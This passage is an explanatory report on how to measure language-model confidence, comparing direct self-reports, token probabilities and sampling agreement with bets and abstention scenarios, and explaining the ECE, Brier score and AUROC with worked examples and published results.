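# Measuring what language models know: direct questions compared with bets and scenarios

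## What is measured, and how a measurement is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It can answer almost any question fluently, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who rely on the answers also want to know how sure the model is. A tester can ask the model directly, or can offer it a choice whose best option depends on how sure it is and infer its confidence from what it picks.

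*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) gives this sample trivia question: which drink did Pope Clement VIII officially recognise as Christian in 1592? Suppose one tester lets a model answer (coffee, say) and then asks how sure it is, and the model replies 85%. Another tester asks the same question under a scoring rule: a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and passing scores zero. This time the model passes. If the model is aiming for points, the two results are inconsistent, because answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above 80%. At 85%, the average gain is 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points.

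The reply "85%" is a self-report, meaning the model's answer to a direct question about its own knowledge, confidence or behaviour. The number is the model's stated confidence. The game with points is a scenario-based probe, which describes a situation and gives the model a choice in it. The model's choice indicates a range for its confidence, called its implied confidence. Passing implies a confidence of 80% or less, but only if the model plays for the highest average score. A model that avoids risk might also pass at 85%. The probe therefore avoids the problem of whether a stated number means anything, but introduces the problem of determining what goal guided the model's choice.

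### Three meanings of "knows"

"What the model knows" can mean whether it can give the right answer. Testers measure this by marking its answers against a key, and the resulting score is called accuracy.

It can also mean confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. Confidence often doesn't match accuracy. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by type of error. Answers containing invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average stated confidence of any type, 0.837 before the attempt and 0.758 after it.

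It can also mean what the model knows about itself: which tasks it can do, and how it would behave in a given situation. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the term "prospective judgement" for a model's assessment of its capability before it tries a problem, such as whether it could answer a reading question without seeing the passage. A tester can check that assessment by asking the question without the passage. A model could do well on the trivia and badly here, or the reverse, so a study that reports one of the three has not measured the others.

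### Confidence before and after the attempt

Confidence in a single question also comes in two versions, and Kale collected both. The model first gave its in-advance confidence: it saw only the question, was told not to solve it, and estimated its likelihood of solving it correctly from 0 to 100%. It solved the problem in a separate request. It then gave its after-the-fact confidence, which was the probability that its answer was correct, after seeing the question and that answer together.

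It is tempting to treat the later figure as a better-informed copy of the earlier one. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that they estimate different things, and the notation makes the point quickly. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ for its answer, and $c = 1$ for a correct result. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

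Confidence stated before an attempt estimates the chance that the model solves the question, averaged over all the attempts it might make, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a maths problem in six attempts out of ten, its ideal confidence beforehand is always 60%, but its ideal confidence afterwards is near 100% on the six correct attempts and near zero on the four wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues conclude that the earlier figure should be scored against the success rate over repeated attempts, and the later one against the correctness of the single answer. A tester who scores both against a single attempt should expect the later figure to look better, because the model can examine its answer before giving it.

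Which figure to collect depends on how it will be used. A system that decides whether to look something up before answering can only use the in-advance figure. A system that decides whether to show a finished answer to a customer can use either, and should use the figure that takes the answer into account if it proves better.

### Token probability and sampling agreement

Researchers often set stated confidence beside two measures that require no question about confidence at all.

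Token probability comes from the model's own arithmetic. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these along an answer of $T$ tokens is the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Long answers get small products however good they are, so testers often take the $T$-th root. A worse problem is that the formula gives the probability of a particular wording, so the probability of one belief is split between "Coffee" and "It was coffee". Multiple choice avoids this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, offered four numbered options and read off the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 immediately after the word "Answer:". For free answers, a common method is to show the model a proposed answer,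 ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the words True and False in the reply. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the score as $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) also report a "P(True)" in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, but they use the label for a different measure. They had no access to token probabilities, and their P(True) is a number that the model wrote out in response to a second request. This report calls that stated confidence, after the fact.

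The practical obstacle to using token probabilities is access, which a tester has to check for the exact model. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can read its token probabilities, but testers of closed models depend on the provider's API, the interface through which outside programs send requests, and providers have been withdrawing the feature. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider of Astra, the stronger of the models it tests, returned an error when asked for token probabilities. In a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. In Google's forum, a poster in the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these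 agree with *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which finds that support now varies with the model variant and how the provider serves it. That variation would also explain why *LLM-FACETS* (2026) could still list OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that return token probabilities.

Sampling agreement needs no special access, but it does need extra requests. The tester sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and takes the share of answers that agree. Testers usually draw a handful of samples or more per question, and *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. With few samples the measure is crude. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers, so their score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The tester also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. This is easy for answers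 like "coffee" but hard for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely match line by line.

Agreement measures whether a model repeats its answer, and a model can repeat a mistake. In the Meyer study, all three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The counts are very small, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since sampling another answer changes the wording without correcting a settled misconception.

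### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

To score any of these measures, a tester needs a confidence number and a verdict of right or wrong for each question. A model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. For example, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

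The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

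Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can minimise it on average only by giving the true probabilities.

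AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

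Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right. Model A assigns every answer a 60% chance of being right. Model B assigns 99% to each of its right answers and 90% to each of its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence when right | 60% | 99% |
| Stated confidence when wrong | 60% | 90% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.354 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.24 | 0.324 |
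| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A has a perfect ECE of 0, because it states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. It gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help find the 40 errors. Model B's average confidence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.954 and its accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.354 if all the answers fall in one bin. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.90², or about 0.324. But it gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.

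Model A scores better on ECE and Brier, but model B scores better on AUROC. In the game from the opening, where a wrong answer loses four points, model A acts on its stated 60%, passes on every question and scores zero. Model B acts on its stated 99% and 90%, answers everything and scores 60 − 160 = −100, so A is still ahead. But a tester who has marked a few dozen of B's answers will notice that those given at 90% are wrong, and will accept only the answers above 95%. B then scores 60, the maximum possible. No amount of marking can improve A's score this way, because A states the same confidence for every answer.

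The Brier score mixes the two properties. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is the error that would remain if every stated value were corrected to its true success rate. A's 0.24 is all refinement, while B's 0.324 is all calibration and can be repaired by correcting the stated values. Because the total doesn't show this split, a Brier score should at least be reported with the score of a forecast that always states the accuracy $a$, which is $a(1-a)$. That score is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and falls to 0.09 at 90%, even though a constant forecast does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

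Real models come close to both extremes. In the Meyer study, DeepSeek Flash got 90 of 99 trivia questions right, so a constant forecast would have scored about 0.083. The model's second-request confidence scored 0.132, which is worse. The model ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but its confidence was too low, averaging 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909, the reverse of B's error.

Repairing a measure of this type is routine. Kumaran and colleagues adjusted the token probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They used 1,000 separate questions to find the best constant, which was 4.1, a large correction. It brought the ECE to 0.046, with an AUROC of 0.90. They state that the procedure cannot change AUROC, which is strictly true for questions with two options, but with four options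 it can change the order of a few answers when they are ranked by confidence.

### Reading the scores in practice

Researchers disagree somewhat about which score matters most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a model that inflates every confidence equally keeps the same AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for comparing stated confidence with sampling agreement, because neither is on a trustworthy scale. Both are right about their own case. Calibration matters most when someone will read "90%" and act on it, but discrimination matters more when the tester has marked questions and can correct the scale, because that correction cannot provide discrimination.

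In Kale's figures, the two change separately. The figures cover 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles, with confidence measured before and after each attempt.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
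| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Kale concludes that confidence after the attempt is generally the better signal, but the table supports a weaker claim. Only three of the changes are large enough for the 95% intervals not to overlap: GPT-5.4's calibration on logic improved, Claude's discrimination on maths rose from chance to good, and Claude's calibration on logic got worse. Calibration on trivia hardly changed. Kale also capped each reply at 450 tokens, which could cut off a long solution. A model that was right to expect success on a maths problem would then look overconfident, so the high ECEs for maths and logic may be partly due to the cap.

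A model's calibration also depends on the questions and the prompt. Kale found an ECE of 0.472 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found ECEs between 0.025 and 0.075 for the same model on six benchmarks of reasoning, code and image questions, using a prompt that had it reflect on its solution before stating a confidence. They also found that whether stated confidence discriminated better than ten-sample agreement varied by model. Stated confidence was better on all six benchmarks for Claude, and agreement was better on all six for Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

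Some faults lie in the scoring itself. ECE depends on how answers are binned. Model B's ECE is 0.354 when 90% and 99% share a bin, but 0.366 if the software puts exactly 90% in the bin below, because the slight underconfidence on right answers then no longer offsets the overconfidence on wrong ones. The difference is trivial here but can be larger with real data, which is a reason to repeat the calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. AUROC does not show how few distinct confidence values a model uses. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a case where a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to go from rejecting 23.6% of the predictions to rejecting 39.7%, because the stated confidences allowed no cut-off in between.

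Errors in the answer key also affect the score. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their automatic scoring had marked wrong, and accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet 5. One entry in the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. When a correct answer given with 95% confidence is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. The researchers did not recheck the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among those still count in the models' favour.

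### Three questions to ask of any measure

The first test of a measure is whether it gives similar results when repeated. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request for confidence. This moved the confidence in between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off. A single reading with a single prompt is therefore a weak basis for a claim about a model.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together measure how well a model's confidence tracks correctness, provided that the tester also reports accuracy. Developers seldom publish these figures, so anyone who needs them will usually have to measure them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4.

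The last check is whether the measured confidence agrees with what the model does. The model in the opening example stated 85% and then passed, a mismatch that could not be detected by scoring the calibration of its stated confidence. Pal and colleagues tested whether better-calibrated models also acted more consistently with their measured confidence. They compared seven models from 2024 and 2025 on betting, using a search tool and standing by an answer when a user objected. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Seven models are few for a correlation, and all are old by now, but the result is reason enough to measure behaviour separately.

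## Asking the model how sure it is

Most testers start with the direct question because it requires only ordinary access to a model. It has five common forms. In the sample prompts below, the dots stand for the question being tested.

| Form | Sample prompt | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with the answer | "… Give your answer, then the chance from 0% to 100% that it is right." | A number from the same reply |
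| Percentage afterwards | After the answer: "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this answer is right?" | A number from a second reply |
| Scale of words | "How likely is this answer to be right? Choose one: unlikely (below 40%), even (40–60%), likely (60–90%), almost certain (above 90%)." | A word that stands for a range |
| Yes or no beforehand | "… Do not answer yet. Would you get this right? Reply Yes or No." | Yes or No |
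| P(True) | "… Proposed answer: coffee. Is this answer true or false?" | The token probability of "True" |

In P(True), the tester asks the model directly whether an answer is true, but measures the probability of the token "True" instead of reading the reply. This gives finer gradations, since a model that would reply "True" to two different answers may put 97% on the word in one case and 55% in the other. The tester needs access to token probabilities to use this method.

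Prompts that ask a model to state its confidence in words need to give the range of probabilities each word covers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offered models seven labels, from "very low" to "very high", and afterwards converted them to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 that the models never saw. "Very high" counted as 100%, so a model that used it for answers it gets right nine times in ten would have looked ten percentage points overconfident just because of the conversion.

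### The founding papers, 2022 to 2024

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 further on examples to state its confidence with each answer. The stated confidence tracked accuracy well, but the skill came from that training, so the paper didn't show that a model can do this when simply asked.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced two measures in 2022, P(True) and P(IK), short for "I know". P(True) is the probability the model gives that a proposed answer is correct, while P(IK) is the probability that it can answer the question without being shown a proposed answer. The researchers trained models to predict P(IK), so a tester can't get it just by asking. The nearest substitute that needs no training is to ask the model, before it answers, whether it knows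 the answer, yes or no.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for models tuned with human feedback, the confidence a model writes out is better calibrated than its token probabilities. This strongly supported asking models directly, since it suggested that testers without access to token probabilities were losing little. A year later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues) found that models' stated confidence was too high and suggested that they might be copying how people express confidence.

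Later results agree with Xiong's finding and suggest that Tian's holds only under some conditions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in six open-weight chat models released in 2024 and 2025. Averaging their figures gives an ECE of 0.22 for token probabilities and 0.61 for stated percentages, the reverse of Tian's ranking. The comparison puts stated percentages at a disadvantage, though, because the testers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn. Token probabilities for the four options can't add up to more than 100%, while the stated percentages added up to between 198% and 315% on average across three forms of the question. The difference would be smaller, and might disappear, if testers asked only about the answer the model chose.

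### Before or after the answer

Whether to ask for a confidence estimate before or after the model answers depends mainly on how the estimate will be used. An intermediate option is to have the model answer first, then assess its ability in a separate conversation where it cannot see the answer.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, used this arrangement for what they call the knowledge-boundary task. They took 453 expert-level questions, 198 from the science set GPQA-Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A model answered each one. In a separate dialogue it saw the question again and replied Yes or No to whether it could solve it. The testers repeated this five times per question and scored the share of cases where the two results matched:

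$$s = \frac{\#(\text{right and Yes}) + \#(\text{wrong and No})}{\#(\text{all})}.$$

The formula is easy to misread. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right would score 70 by always replying No and 30 by always replying Yes, although neither habit distinguishes the questions it can solve from the others. A coin toss would score about 50. The paper lists a random baseline of 20.2 for this task, which doesn't follow from its formula. It would be more informative to report separately how often Yes goes with a right answer and how often No goes with a wrong one.

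Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025. To compare them with people, they used a shorter version of the benchmark in which this was the only self-awareness task, with 15 questions. The self-awareness scores from that version are therefore knowledge-boundary scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 62.7, followed by GPT-5 Thinking at 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 52.0 and the older Claude 3 Haiku 29.3. Twelve of the 18 models scored below 50. Fifteen questions are too few to rank the models, but on material this hard, a score far below 50 probably means the model kept replying Yes to questions it then failed.

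The paper also reports that the weakest of three human groups beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%, but I would give this comparison little weight.

 

High-school students facing expert-level physics can earn most of the points by admitting that they can't do it.

### In the same conversation or a fresh one

When a tester asks a model for its confidence later in the same conversation, the answer appears in the transcript as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the confidence a model reports. They put a question and an answer in the transcript, with the answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They used three forms of the confidence question (P(True), a percentage and the seven labels) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested a small and a large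 version of each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ran a further check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Confidence was higher when the answer stood in the model's turn. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six open-weight models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Smallest difference among the six | 7.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest difference among the six | 31.2 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
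| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect also appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU without the answer options, with average differences of 7.5 to 19.6 points. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Both small values under percentages and words come from Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 3 27B showed a difference of about three points or less on the mathematics.

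The researchers call this an ownership bias. They say a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it would have answered differently if it had not been confident. The MMLU test doesn't fit this explanation well, because the testers inserted each of the four options, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. The confidence rose because of the text's position in the transcript or something that changed along with it. The prompts asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and the user's version introduced the question as one that came with an answer. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. It does count against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as the main influence here, since that would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

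Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's whenever asking how confident the model is. This is easy to do, and moving the answer to the user's message lowered the average Brier score from 0.547 to 0.352 for percentages, from 0.297 to 0.208 for P(True), and from 0.433 to 0.181 for words. One option in four is right, so a constant forecast of 25% for every option would score 0.1875. Only the result for words is better than that, and only slightly. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better discrimination and how much from a general lowering of confidence that was too high.

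A fresh conversation removes the sign that the answer came from the model, but it also removes the model's reasoning, which may contain the best evidence that the answer is wrong. A tester can paste the reasoning into the new conversation, but this may carry over whatever led the model to its answer the first time.

### A number or a word

Numbers allow finer distinctions and need no conversion, while words suit applications that show users the model's confidence in words. Words were better calibrated in the experiment just described. When the answer was in the model's turn, the average ECE was 0.50 for words and 0.61 for percentages. When the answer was in the user's message, it was 0.24 for words and 0.43 for percentages.

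*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which numbers worked better than words for a different purpose, weighting votes between answers. The researchers drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally. It rose to 75.3% when the model labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" and the answers counted for three, two or one votes. It reached 78.3% when the model gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 and the score was used as the weight. Three labels leave little room to rank 16 answers, but each condition also had its own prompt, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement.

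The main study in that paper tested 30 open-weight models, mostly of modest size, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, it compared the 0-to-10 confidence score each model wrote along with its answer with the token probability of the option the model chose. This score is the "linguistic confidence" of the title, although news coverage described it as confidence expressed in words.

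The model's stated confidence and its token probability, each averaged over whole tasks, had a correlation of 0.48 across combinations of task, model and prompt. Across the questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding which answers to trust. A model can be more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones by both measures, even if its stated confidence hardly indicates which individual answers have the higher token probability.

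The correlation is weak partly because both measures stay near the top of their scales in tuned models, and two nearly constant quantities can't correlate much. Where the stated numbers were more spread out, the correlation was higher, but their average distance from the token probabilities was also larger. Zhang and colleagues tried instructing the models to report their final-layer probabilities, but this brought no significant improvement.

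The study found a low correlation between the stated number and token probability, so the number can't be treated as a readout of that probability, at least in models of this class. The stated number could still be right, because token probability is an imperfect guide to correctness. Each could carry separate information, and when a tester can get both, a high stated number with a low token probability is a useful warning.

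### With or without reasoning

Neither study let the models reason in writing before they answered. Zhang and colleagues told them to give the answer and score without an explanation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the most probable of the permitted replies. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before replying, so the results may not carry over to them.

Reasoning after the attempt lets a model check its answer before rating it, which is a good reason to allow it. Reasoning before the attempt spoils the measurement, because a model that can reason without limit can solve the problem and then report its confidence in the solution. The tester would then record after-the-fact confidence as a prediction. Kale's instruction not to solve the problem and a tight limit on reasoning are two safeguards against this.

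There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its thinking mode. On the 15 knowledge-boundary questions, it scored 48.0 with thinking and 49.3 without, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few questions.

### Calibration on the hardest questions

The most widely quoted calibration figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions that the company built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence in one reply, and a second model grades the answer. The published calibration error is a slight variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never below the ECE for the same bins.

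The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. The last column, calculated for this report, shows roughly what the model's error would have been if it had stated 100% every time.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
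| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

The stronger models have much lower errors, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview this doesn't seem to come from judging its own answers better. Its error is only four points below that of a model claiming certainty throughout (last column), so nearly all its advantage over Llama 4 Maverick comes from getting more questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are each about 20 points below, which indicates that they lowered their confidence on many questions. Progress also hasn't been steady. One model on Scale AI's August 2025 board, with an accuracy of 20.3%, had an error of 34, lower than any in the table.

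These errors would be smaller on ordinary questions, because the organisers sent an exact-answer question to human review only if several leading models had failed it. This selects for questions that models get wrong, including those they get wrong with confidence. Mistakes in the answer key would probably inflate the calibration errors too. According to the same wiki article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect.

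Models have improved since February. Scale Labs now runs a newer version of the test, called Diamond, on which Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an accuracy of 53.2%. At that accuracy, even a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of only about 47, lower than GPT-5 Pro's on the older set. Comparisons of calibration error across generations should therefore include accuracy.

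### Why stated confidence runs high

The best-documented cause of poor calibration is post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text (a base model) into an assistant that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated its effect from that of the chat format by testing six models in three ways on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it, while accuracy rose slightly. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore came from post-training, and the chat format added a little.

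Zhang and colleagues also found that stated scores were better calibrated in base models, with an ECE of 0.191, than in tuned ones, with 0.287. That comparison is less well controlled because the two groups had different prompts, and the base models' prompt included two worked examples with middling confidence scores.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues review several mechanisms proposed in earlier papers. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on those scores learns to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences concentrates probability on one favoured answer and reduces it for alternatives that might be right. The first mechanism would mainly affect what a model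 writes about its confidence, and the second would mainly affect its token probabilities, so both could occur together. Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem more generally to training that favours giving an answer over admitting ignorance.

Post-training can't fully explain why stated percentages are poorly calibrated. In the same MMLU experiment, the base models already had an average ECE of 0.39 when asked for a percentage, even though their token probabilities were well calibrated. The average was 0.61 after tuning and with the chat format. The base models' result fits Xiong's suggestion that models imitate how people express certainty, since base models learn almost entirely from human text. Another possible explanation is that base models handle an unfamiliar rating scale badly. Varying the scale while keeping the question fixed could help distinguish between these explanations.

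If ordinary training doesn't tie the confidence number a model writes to its chance of being right, a tester can't expect a better prompt to do so. The natural remedy is then to train the model directly to report its confidence accurately. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that this can work. Some newer methods reward calibrated confidence during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Li and colleagues cite one such method from 2025 that also improved the model's task performance. Other methods use the better-calibrated base model to guide its tuned version.

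Such training changes how the model converts whatever signal it has into a number. The training needs marked questions, and the conversion may hold only for questions like them. Kadavath and colleagues found that their trained P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated there. A tester who receives a model advertised as calibrated should therefore try it on a kind of question the developer is unlikely to have used, and should compute AUROC as well as ECE.

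## Designing a choice that reveals confidence

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, traces the idea that choices reveal degrees of belief to the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti (1937) and Leonard Savage (1954). In this tradition, someone who would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a 70% degree of belief in rain. The inference assumes that the person wants the money, values every cent equally and values it the same whether or not it rains. All of these assumptions can fail for people, and it is even less clear that they hold for language models.

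The simplest choice is between two bets with the same payoff. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes offering someone either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true. Choosing the bet on P shows that the person thinks P is more likely than Q, but not how likely they think either one is. To put a number on their confidence, the tester has to vary the stakes or the odds and see where the choice changes.

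### Points for answering and passing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence $c$ that answers expects

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c)(-\lambda) = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda .$$

This is at least zero when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is the decision threshold. At λ = 1 it is 0.5, at λ = 4 it is 0.8 and at λ = 9 it is 0.9. A tester who wants a particular threshold $t$ sets the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. For other payoffs, with $r$ for a right answer, $-w$ for a wrong one and $a$ for abstaining, the threshold is $(a+w)/(r+w)$.

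A single choice only shows whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, but choices at two penalties can give a range. If a model is maximizing its average score, answering at λ = 4 and abstaining at λ = 9 implies a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. Adding a penalty of 17/3, or about 5.67, would split that range at 0.85. Equally spaced penalties give very unequal ranges. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, but raising it from 9 to 10 moves the threshold by less than a percentage point.

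Bracketing only works if the model's confidence stays the same while the penalty changes. A model that reasons before it replies might check its work more carefully under a heavy penalty and reach a different answer, or have better grounds for the same one. The tester can prevent this by generating the answer once, then asking the model in a fresh conversation for each penalty whether to submit or withhold it. It also helps to test every penalty instead of stopping once the range is narrow enough. A model that abstains at λ = 4 but answers at λ = 9 has no implied confidence, and a tester who stopped early would miss this.

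Choices close to the threshold are weak evidence, because a mistake there costs little. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give the expected loss from the wrong choice as

$$(1+\lambda)\left|c - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right| .$$

The model in the opening example gave up only a quarter of a point by passing at 85%. A model that answered at 50% under the same penalty would lose 1.5 points on average, which is much harder to explain as a small error.

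A reward for abstaining can set the same threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a version in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so answering is better when confidence is above $t$. The two versions rank every policy in the same order, but they read differently in a prompt because one presents a possible loss and the other a sure gain. A tester shouldn't assume that a model treats them alike.

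### How much to bet

A bet with a free choice of stake could in principle reveal a bettor's confidence as a number in one step. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and its market price is $m$. A bettor with capital $W$ believes the event has probability $p > m$ and spends a fraction $f$ of that capital on contracts. It ends with $W(1-f+f/m)$ if the event happens and $W(1-f)$ if it doesn't.

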